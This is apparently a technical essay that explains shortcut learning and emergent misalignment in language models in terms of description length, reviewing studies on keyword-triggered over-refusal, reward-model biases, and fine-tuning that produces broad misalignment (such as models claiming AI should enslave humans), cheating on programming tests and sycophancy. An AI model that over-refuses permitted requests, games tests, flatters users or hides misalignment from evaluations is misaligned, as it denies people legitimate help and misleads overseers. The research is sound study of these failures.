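Shah and colleagues built artificial datasets to test how strongly networks prefer simpler features. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. One feature needed a single piece, while the other 49 needed four each because the classes alternated in five bands. Every feature predicted the label perfectly.

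Shuffling the simplest feature across the test cases reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other features barely changed it. Likewise, when images placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

They then made the simplest feature uninformative in 10% of cases, which limited its accuracy to 95%. The networks still relied on it alone, though any other feature would have given 100%. Given enough data, an ideal compressor would switch to another feature, because the errors add about 0.1 bits per case to the description length. Unless the datasets were too small to justify switching, gradient descent favoured the simple feature more strongly than MDL would.

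The strength of this preference also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a variant that learns different features at more similar rates. In one experiment, a pixel added to images of digits gave away the label in training but not in testing. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the digit as well as the pixel, but ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.

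### Tone, format and agreement

Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many simple features can predict the choices in such data. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in labelled text and applies it to RewardBench2, a collection of test cases for reward models. In the safety cases, nearly every apologetic refusal had the same label, so a model could get those cases right by recognising an apologetic tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%, and looks for the source of such biases in the training data.

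"Say what the rater likes" is a more worrying candidate, but it predicts some sets of choices better than others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three sets of human choices, the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than the others. In one set, where people chose among four answers, they chose the most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. A feature this weak compresses the data very little. If the more agreeable of two answers were the preferred one 60% of the time, the rule would save 0.03 bits per choice, and even a 50-bit rule would need about 1,700 choices to save as many bits as it takes to state.

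Agreeing with users predicts reward much better when most of their claims are true, because honest answers then agree with them too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* warns that rewarding such answers could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

### Why more data can help and then hurt

In the coloured-digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, networks had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least five. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, red went with the large digits and green with the small, and in the other the colours were reversed. In some versions of the task, each image also had a watermark in the last column of 32 pixels, taken from its environment's own bank of random patterns.

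In one experiment there were no watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from the same environment. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, and specifying the correct answers given colour took another 0.81 bits per image. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. If shape took 1,000 bits more to describe than colour, it would give the shorter total description once there were more than about 1,200 images.

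In the other experiment the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also reversed 15% of the labels at random, so shape was right only 85% of the time and left 0.61 bits per image to encode. A network could do better by memorising all 100 watermarks, 50 for each environment. It could then identify the environment from the watermark and use the environment and colour together to predict the label, even a reversed one. This solution takes many bits to describe and is useless in an environment with new watermarks, but with enough images it gives the shortest total description.

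Marty and colleagues estimated the model cost of each feature by shuffling all the others, so that only that feature could help, and calculating the prequential regret of networks trained on the shuffled data. They estimated the residual cost by measuring the trained network's loss on the original mixture of images. They also considered networks that had learned only a rough version of a feature, such as the crude outlines of digits, because this might give the shortest description for a while.

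The researchers shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell, to find out which feature a network trained on the original images relied on. Without watermarks, networks trained on little data relied on colour and those trained on more relied on shape. With watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as the networks learned the watermarks. Noisier colours made networks switch from colour to shape with less data, and noisier labels made them switch from shape to watermarks with less data. With larger banks of watermarks, the switch from shape to watermarks took more data. The correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switches covers all these variations.

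There can therefore be a range of dataset sizes that favours the robust feature. Smaller datasets favour a simple shortcut, and larger ones favour a complex, environment-specific solution. The range can also be empty. Suppose forty clerks wrote the bank's approved answers, each with their own habits, and the layout of a request reveals which clerk handled it. A model might learn a simple rule (100 bits, plus 0.3 bits per case), a principle (2,000 bits, plus 0.1 per case), or the principle together with every clerk's habits (10,000 bits, plus 0.05 per case). By the crossover formula, the principle alone is shortest between 9,500 and 160,000 cases. If the principle and habits together took only 2,400 bits, plus the same 0.05 per case, the principle alone would never be shortest. The model would switch directly from the rule to the principle with habits at 9,200 cases.

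Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes help, because the environment-specific solution then takes too many bits to be worth learning. For approved answers, it seems better to remove the benefit of learning the clerks' habits. The model would have no separate habits to learn if the clerks all applied the principle consistently, and it couldn't predict their mistakes from the request if those mistakes were random. Answers from more clerks would also help, since a longer list of habits takes more bits to describe, as a larger bank of watermarks does.

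The experiments cover only very small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each candidate solution used its own separate set of features, whereas real features overlap and a model can partly use several of them. This may be why the real networks switched gradually. The dataset sizes cannot be applied to language models, but the argument for two switches does not depend on images.

### Refusals that fit two rules

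Suppose a developer has 10,000 requests with approved responses. Half the requests are harmful, and each of these contains at least one of twenty words such as "kill", "steal" and "shoot". The approved response is to refuse. The other half are harmless and contain none of the words, and the approved response is to help. The rules "refuse when one of these words appears" and "avoid helping with harm" both fit every case.

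At 17 bits per word, the word rule takes 340 bits. If the principle takes 2,000 bits, as in the bank example, the word rule is 1,660 bits shorter. A million more requests of these two kinds would not change that, because neither rule makes errors on them. Only a request on which the rules disagree adds to the bits needed to encode the word rule's errors. Such a request can be harmless but contain a listed word ("Where can I shoot a good photo?"), or harmful but contain none.

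The table shows what happens when such counterexamples replace some of the 10,000 requests, with half of the total still containing a listed word. A receiver can see which requests contain one, so the sender only has to pick out the exceptions within each half. (The few bits that say how many exceptions there are do not appear in the totals.)

| Counterexamples | Word rule and exceptions | Principle |
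|---|---|---|
| None | 340 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 50 varied harmless requests with a listed word | 740 | 2,000 |
| 300 of the same kind | 1,970 | 2,000 |
| 150 of the same kind and 150 harmful requests without a listed word | 2,270 | 2,000 |
| 300 harmless requests about shooting a photo | about 360 | 2,000 |

The first fifty counterexamples each add 8 bits to the shortcut's description. If all the counterexamples are harmless requests with a listed word, the principle becomes the shorter description at about 310 counterexamples, or 3% of the data. If half are harmful requests without a listed word, about 250 are enough, because it takes more bits to identify exceptions when they occur among requests both with and without a listed word.

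The 300 requests about photographs hardly matter, because one extra clause covers them all: help if "photo" appears with "shoot". A developer who finds one false refusal and adds hundreds of variations on it will mostly teach the model one such clause. The counterexamples need to be varied enough that no short addition to the word rule can cover them.

### Counterexamples in practice

Safety training seems to produce shortcuts of this sort, and the choice of counterexamples matters a lot. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless requests from one of two sources. The first was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions. The second was a set of only 248 requests, which GPT-4o produced by removing the harm from the harmful training requests and keeping everything else. For example,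 a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally.

A version of Llama 3 without its original safety training refused 57% of ordinary harmless requests after training with Alpaca, and 21% after training with the rewritten requests. On grade-school maths problems, the refusal rates were 96% and 1%. When the rewritten requests were less similar to the harmful originals, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests, about as many as with Alpaca. This fits the calculation, in which harmless requests that the shortcut already gets right add nothing to the number of bits needed to encode its errors.

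The improvement came with some loss of safety. On one test, the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it was 86% before safety training. The refusals of maths problems suggest a shortcut much broader than a list of dangerous words. Xue and colleagues found that harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "Can you help me", can also come to trigger refusals.

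Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately linked refusals to particular words. Their 256 safety examples all explained why the request was harmful. In each of five versions of the data, they also added a stock refusal to the responses to requests containing one chosen word. They then tested the models on 50 harmless requests for each word. When the chosen word was "shoot", the model properly answered 72% of the harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when there were no stock refusals. Stock refusals for other words caused no such drop in requests with "shoot". For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the stock refusals were for other words, so most of that drop had a different cause.

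In another test, Llama 3.1 properly answered 39% of the harmless requests when its safety training used only stock refusals. When the training used only explanations, it answered 71% and still complied with only 2% to 6% of directly harmful requests. Adding even a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", to the explanations reduced the 71% to 44%. Kim and Kim did not measure description lengths, but the result is consistent with an account based on them. A model can predict an opening that is the same in every safety response from a few words of the request, but to predict an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to work out what the request is about.

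A model needs more counterexamples to abandon a shortcut when the intended feature is harder to learn. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured this difficulty with the prequential code. They trained small networks on 200,000 sequences of numbers in which the presence of a 2 was the shortcut. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which was equally easy to learn, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate the errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the networks kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. The code for that feature took about 398,000 bits, twice as many as a plain list of the labels, so on this estimate no number of counterexamples could have made it the shorter description.

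Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of approved answers. As the intended feature became harder to learn, the share of counterexamples GPT-2 needed rose from 1% to 5% and then to 50%. Pretraining can make this share much smaller. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), fully pretrained RoBERTa switched to the intended feature with 10 counterexamples in 10,000.

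### Shortcuts in written reasoning

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* defines a shortcut as a rule that gives the intended answer on every training input but has a shorter description than the intended rule. If a shortcut exists, a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits the data will not choose the intended one. For example, the intended rule might accept strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s. Among strings of up to four digits, it accepts only 01 and 0011. Listing those two can take fewer bits than stating the rule, but the list wrongly rejects 000111.

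The paper applies this definition to models that solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. On familiar problems, the ordinary model is at little disadvantage, because it can imitate the recursive one and its guarantee is worse by at most a constant factor.

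A rule that fits the training data can still fail on unfamiliar problems. Suppose a rule that reads the whole record fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits by reading only the current subproblem. The paper proves that the shorter rule must get at least one of the training subproblems wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. If it got them all right, it would also work from the subproblem alone, and so would be shorter than the shortest rule that does, which is impossible.

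The experiments used transformers with about 10 million weights, trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on solutions no longer than those in training. On solutions 25% to 50% longer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's was 99.3%. The recursive model's accuracy fell only on much longer solutions, to 76.4% on those more than five times the training limit.

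Poor accuracy alone does not show that the ordinary model had learned a shortcut, so the experimenters planted shortcuts in the datasets. In one dataset, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in training, but not in testing. The ordinary model gave the planted number on 93% of the test problems and the right answer on 7%. Across six such datasets, it gave the shortcut's answer on 70% to 99% of test problems, although it scored at least 99.7% on familiar ones. The recursive model, which could not see the planted clues, scored between 86% and 99.7%.

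The theorem concerns an ideal learner that picks the shortest rule, but the planted shortcuts are good evidence that gradient descent can do the same. The recursive model avoided them only because its designers knew which parts of the record were irrelevant. Developers can do something similar in value training when they know a feature should not matter, for instance by removing the clerk's layout from the bank's requests. They cannot remove the word "shoot", because whether a request is harmful depends partly on its words, so they need counterexamples for that kind of shortcut.

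## Why pretrained language models learn broad traits from narrow examples

In the refusal example, the word rule took 340 bits and the principle "avoid helping with harm" took 2,000. A pretrained language model may need only a short pointer to the idea of harm, but it would still need most of the 340 bits for the list of twenty words, because the list is more arbitrary. If the pointer took 50 bits, the principle would be the shorter description even before the developer added any counterexamples.

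The conditional description length of a principle, written K(principle | pretrained model), is the length of the shortest program that gives the answers the principle requires when the program can also use the pretrained model. It is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) with the model's weights as y. This is the relevant measure of a principle's complexity in fine-tuning. A concept that the model already represents has a shorter conditional description than an arbitrary condition that training has to build, regardless of their lengths in English.

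Any program that works gives an upper limit on this quantity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a version of it that allows for imperfect answers:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

T is a task, δ is a target score and θ is the model's weights. The researchers searched for short programs, which could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. On grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such a program. A 4,358-bit program, about as long as 545 characters of plain text, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. The bit count excludes the standard software libraries that the program calls.

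Reaching the best possible score took far more bits. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about five million after pretraining alone. After its developers also trained it to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. That later training included data for the same maths test, which explains part of the drop. Still, each stage of training changes which behaviours the next stage can bring out with few bits.

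### Emergent misalignment

These measurements concern skills. The closest direct test for character traits was accidental. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey.

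The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment mostly disappeared, which suggests that the models had learned something about the intentions of the code's author. This contrast isn't reliable in every model. In Nadaf's runs on a model with 14 billion weights, the insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5% to 8.0%.

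Narrow training can produce broad traits other than malice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models that acquired a broad ideology from training on one deliberately chosen narrow stance.

The compression explanation depends on the fact that the training data fit two policies equally well. One is "give harmful answers". The other is "give harmful answers about this subject, and otherwise behave as before", which needs an extra condition.

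### The general solution and the narrow one

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why training doesn't produce the second policy. They had GPT-4o write subtly incorrect answers to ordinary questions and fine-tuned other models on those answers. In their 2025 experiments, a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 bad medical answers gave misaligned replies to general questions about 40% of the time and bad medical advice about 60% of the time.

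Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned was surprisingly hard. The researchers first mixed the bad medical answers with good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they added enough good advice to remove the broad misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They had more success when they also ran the model on text about other subjects during training and penalised it for making different predictions from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned replies to the general questions.

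Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. In the simplest version, each was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer. They scaled each vector up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical answers at each size. The general vector reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm. When they mixed random noise into each vector, the loss rose faster for the narrow one. When they removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and kept training it, the model went back to the general solution. They got the same results when they trained small sets of extra weights instead of a vector.

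In the conference version of the work, Soligo and colleagues also compared the general and narrow vectors on pretraining text. They found that the general vector changes the model's predictions on this text more than a narrow vector of the same norm does. They take this as a sign that pretraining made the general concept more significant to the model.

### From norm and noise to bits

The noise test measures description length only indirectly, but it comes closer than the other measurements. Both vectors contain 5,120 numbers, so their parameter counts are equal, and a smaller norm doesn't necessarily mean a shorter description, as the linear model with two inputs showed. Noise tolerance is more informative because a solution that tolerates more noise can be sent with less precision. In a code that treats all directions alike, each doubling of the tolerated noise saves about one bit per number.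 If the general vector tolerated twice as much noise for the same rise in loss, its description would be about 5,120 bits shorter.

But a code that treats all directions alike ignores what the model learned in pretraining, which conditional description length is supposed to take into account. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics lack a strong theoretical grounding, that they have not validated these metrics for prediction, and that they ran no pretraining experiments to test their hypotheses about where the general concept comes from.

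The general solution's lower loss also complicates the explanation, because gradient descent could reach that solution without any preference for simplicity. In the earlier comparisons, simplicity decided between solutions that fitted the data equally well. Some of the difference in loss may come from the experiment itself. The penalty pulled the narrow model away from the best settings for the medical answers alone, which would be expected to raise its loss somewhat. The return to the general solution is better evidence, since it shows that a model already at the narrow solution can lower its loss by moving away from it.

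A model that misbehaves everywhere can predict bad medical answers better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. One suggested reason is that the narrow model has to split its probability between good and bad answers when it is unclear whether a question is medical. A question about protein shakes, for example, might be about medicine, cooking or sport. If the narrow model gives an average probability of 95% to a question being medical, and the same probability to the bad answer, it loses 0.074 bits per question compared with the broad model, or about 444 bits over 6,000 questions. Large errors on a few questions can add up to a similar loss. If the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 100% on 99 questions in 100 but only 1% on the remaining one, it loses about 400 bits on the 60 questions it gets wrong.

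On this account, the condition lengthens the description of both the model and the residual errors, so the general policy is shorter in both parts of the two-part code. But a model could treat every doubtful question as medical with almost no penalty, and that would not explain why it recommends crime to somebody who says they are bored. The hedging account predicts that a narrow model's confidence in bad answers should fall as questions become less clearly medical, which researchers could test.

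### Characters learned in pretraining

Hedging explains at most why a condition adds complexity, not why bad medical advice and contempt for humanity belong to one trait. A common answer is that pretraining teaches a model about kinds of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

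The proposal can be expressed in bits. Suppose that nine in ten writers in the pretraining text who give harmful medical advice are also harmful on other subjects. Once the model has seen the bad medical answers, picking out the generally harmful writer takes −log2 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and picking out the one who is harmful only about medicine takes −log2 0.1 = 3.3 bits. More bad medical answers don't change the odds, because both writers would have given them. The persona explanation is therefore compatible with the compression explanation, because it is a claim about which descriptions pretraining has made short.

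Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many separate features, and checked which features became more active after training on bad advice. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly was one they named the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

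The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Someone who already has the model and the list of features needs only 21 bits to name one of them, plus a few more to say how strongly to apply it. That is a short description of a change in behaviour across so many subjects. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer but no examples of bad ones. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

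But if naming a feature takes so few bits, adding a condition should take few too. A "medical" feature would take about another 21 bits, plus a few to specify how to combine the two. The condition would not shorten the description of entirely medical training data, but it would for mixed data. With 1,000 bad medical answers among 6,000, a model that ignored the subject would need 0.65 bits per question to specify whether the answer is good or bad, or 3,900 bits in total. An ideal compressor would therefore add the condition. Yet the models that Soligo and colleagues trained on this proportion of bad answers became broadly misaligned. Either gradient descent needs many more bits to build the condition than it takes to name two features, or it misses a shorter description that is available.

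A third possibility is that these models learn a condition other than the intended one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data hid the misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data. A developer who runs only the general tests could mistake such a model for a safe one.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before any bad training by running the same responses through an unmodified model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal state gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped far more than random ones would. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning,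 misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing.

Removing the directions also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn. The result therefore supports the persona explanation less strongly than it seems to, because it shows that this model needed the directions to learn the behaviour at all, not that they are responsible for the spread in particular. Another of Nadaf's results bears more directly on description length. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than concentrating it, even after allowing for the greater variety of the text. A narrow policy would need a condition for each subject, while the general policy would be no longer than before.

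Nadaf also found that none of the directions associated with the persona were flat. The loss rose about seven times as steeply along them as along random directions. This counts against treating norm and precision as two measures of the same simplicity. A small change along a steep direction has a large effect, so the norm can be small, but the sender must specify the change more precisely. All these measurements come from a single model.

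### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads like any learned behaviour, to whatever resembles the training data, and they reject the persona explanation. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and measured how far each one lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal state before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

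The figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and chose the layer with the best correlation in each case. But the pattern held across many layers, so the choice of layer didn't create it.

In one experiment, researchers rewrote training data from advice into code without changing the content. For example, a bad answer about blood donation became a function that returns the wrong eligibility. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. If the model were inferring only what sort of person would say such things, the format should have mattered much less.

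Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets acquire nearly the same internal direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats, but found that no single direction transfers to every model. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between medical advice and insecure code the similarity was −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

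These results rule out the simplest version of the general solution, in which fine-tuning switches on one trait with equal strength everywhere, but fine-tuning could still bring out a persona more strongly in contexts similar to its training data. Li and colleagues argue against this too, because models they had instructed to be evil showed no overall relation between distance and harm. The average correlation was −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average is weak evidence about how a persona behaves.

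The main lesson for the compression explanation is that description length, if it explains the spread from narrow examples to broad traits, must depend on how the model represents the training text and not only on what the text means. A bad answer about blood donation means the same thing whether it is written as advice or as a function, but the simplest change to the model that fits the advice has different effects from the simplest change that fits the function.

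Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. The internal state that a prompt produced before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They then trained a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of each update, hoping that one would reach an equally low loss with less misalignment. None did, as the best such improvement on their largest sets of questions was only 1 to 5 points out of 100.

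That agrees with the finding that ordinary training seldom reaches the narrow solution. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the search is limited, because different schedules may all lead to the same solution. They also used answers written by people, to check that the effect doesn't depend on text from another language model. Unpopular answers to chemistry questions produced broad misalignment, and the most popular answers produced less of it. Some of what researchers measure as a bad trait may be the loss of earlier safety training.

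### What changes the spread

If a preference for small weights caused trained behaviours to spread to other subjects, changing that preference should change the spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models showed a trained behaviour on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects, across five models and many training settings. After a standard transformation of these percentages, the points for each pair of subjects lay close to a single line. A model that gave more unsafe medical advice also gave more unsafe advice about home repairs, by a predictable amount.

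Changing the strength of weight decay or limiting the number of independent directions in which the weights could change moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope. In the most closely examined model, neither setting changed the slope by more than 0.13. This counts against norm as the main cause, although weight decay may be too weak to show its effect in a short fine-tuning run.

Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. For medical advice and home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Models trained only in the later layers could therefore learn the unsafe medical advice with it spreading less to home repairs. One possible explanation is that a change with a short description can affect many subjects in the earlier layers but not in the later ones. The shortest available description would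 then depend on which layers training can change. The result didn't hold for excessive flattery, which spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers were trained.

Restricting a behaviour to one condition can also add little complexity. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on behaviours such as flattering users and mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 fixed opening instructions. They tested whether the behaviour appeared under other instructions. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Behaviour learned under an instruction that put the model in a state far from its default tended to stay confined to that instruction. The correlations between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was confined were 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models tested.

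The researchers could also cause the spread by first training a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it did with no instruction, then teaching it to cheat on programming tests under the playful one. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than under others. The first step eliminated that difference, but for goblins it only reduced the difference from 61.9 points to 51.3.

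Language models recognise medical questions easily, so difficulty recognising them is probably not why narrow misalignment is hard to learn. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily confine a behaviour to a context it already associates with a distinct character. Models usually associate medical questions with the ordinary assistant.

### From bad traits to values

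This mechanism should apply to good traits as well as bad ones. If a few thousand narrow examples of cruelty can make a model generally cruel, a similar number of honest examples might make it generally honest. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Experiments that teach models good values also rely on narrow examples producing broad traits.

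Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training a model on one value that developers want generalises to other values. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on all 66, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They then tried to predict, from the base models before this training, which values would generalise to which others.

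The similarity of two values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing about how values spread, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal states when it acted on the two values predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.89 for any measure of this kind. Two principles with similar descriptions can therefore be very different for a model. A developer can't estimate K(principle | pretrained model) by reading the principle, and even the model's internal states leave most of the variation in how values spread unexplained.

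The measurements partly answer the objection that the choice of code is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues computed how similar every pair of values was in each model, and these patterns had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. Models from different developers seem to arrange values in much the same way, so the code that pretraining supplies may not be very arbitrary. However, the similarity between values doesn't measure their description length, and models that learned from similar text could also share the same mistakes.

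Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 different sets of six values. The more similar the six values were in the model's internal state, the better the model kept to them after testers inserted a response that violated them into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to how well the model kept to them. Values that the model already represents as similar may take less information to learn as one trait, although the study did not measure description lengths.

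Training a model to have one broad trait can also teach it unwanted ones. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic and found that the models agreed with users too readily and made substantially more errors. Kindness and accuracy don't conflict in principle, but in much of what people write, being kind means not correcting others. Training only on examples of warm answers leaves a model free to learn both warmth and excessive agreement, and if pretraining has already linked the two, learning warmth alone takes extra bits.

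## When adding reasons shortens the description

A developer who wants warm answers without excessive agreement could add a sentence to each training answer that says why the answer is right. According to the fourth premise of the compression explanation, such rationales make the principle cheaper to learn. But a rationale is also text, and it takes bits to encode. If R is a rationale and D is the set of approved answers, sending R first shortens the message only if

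L(R) + L(D|R) < L(D).

Listing the 50 exceptions to the rule about account holders among the bank's 1,000 requests took 282 bits. Suppose a 120-bit rationale, which says that what matters is the customer's own free choice, lets a receiver work out 45 of these exceptions from the requests themselves. Listing the other five takes log2 C(1000, 5), or about 43 bits, so the total falls from 282 bits to about 163.

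With 100 requests and five exceptions, listing the exceptions takes only 26 bits. Adding the same rationale then makes the description longer, even if it explains all five.

| Requests | Exceptions | List of exceptions | Rationale, plus the exceptions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 26 bits | at least 120 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 282 | 163 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,858 | 570 |

The rationale adds a fixed number of bits, like the description of the model in the account by Marty and colleagues, while the number of bits it saves grows with the number of cases. At these rates, it starts to shorten the total description at about 500 requests. The figure of 120 bits is for a receiver who already understands what a free choice is, as a pretrained model might.

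A rationale also has to be accurate enough to shorten the description. With 1,000 requests, this one must explain at least 26 of the 50 exceptions. If it explained 45 but also wrongly marked as exceptions 100 requests that the ordinary rule got right, correcting those mistakes would bring the total to 288 bits, slightly more than the plain list. A rationale that predicts nothing only adds its own length, whether it is false or, like "privacy matters to us", true.

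### A separate reason for every answer

Developers often attach a different explanation to each training answer, which takes many more bits. Suppose each explanation has 40 tokens and encoding each token with the pretrained model takes an average of 2 bits. A thousand explanations then take 80,000 bits, while the yes/no answers take at most 1,000. Explaining only the 50 exceptions would still take 4,000 bits, compared with 282 for listing them.

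The comparison changes if the principle makes the explanations predictable. A model that has learned the principle might predict the rough content of each explanation and need only 50 bits for the wording, instead of 80. With yes/no answers alone, the 2,000-bit principle needed about 8,000 cases to give a shorter description than the simple rule. If it also saves 30 bits on every explanation, it needs only about 63 cases. The explanations make the whole message much longer, but the principle becomes part of its shortest description after far fewer cases. This works only if the explanations follow from one principle, because the principle can't predict explanations that each cite a different consideration.

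A model could also use the principle to write explanations but keep using the simple rule to choose answers. Applying the principle to the answers as well would give a shorter description, because a model that already has the principle needs only a few more bits to do so. But gradient descent does not always find the shortest description.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measured how reasons affect the number of bits needed to encode the answers. They used 10,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People had marked the words that mattered and written explanations, such as "Being in a crowd means not alone" for a contradiction. The researchers added these reasons to the models' input and calculated the prequential code length of the labels. Both kinds of reason shortened the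 code, and the marked words shortened it more than the explanations did. When the models saw only the marked words, the code was almost as short as with the full sentences and the markings.

The result supports part of the fourth premise, but it measures only L(D|R), the length of the data given the reasons, and doesn't count the length of the reasons themselves. A choice among three labels takes at most 1.58 bits, so an explanation would have to take less than that to shorten the total. The people who wrote the explanations also knew the right label, and their explanations can reveal it. The explanations greatly shortened the code even when the models didn't see the sentences being explained.

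In another experiment, Perez and colleagues marked the paragraphs that a model needed to answer a question. The marks shortened the description most when the model was partway through learning. The models apparently had to learn some of the task before they could use the marks, and with enough data they learned to do without them. A comparison made only at the end of training on a large dataset could therefore miss much of the benefit.

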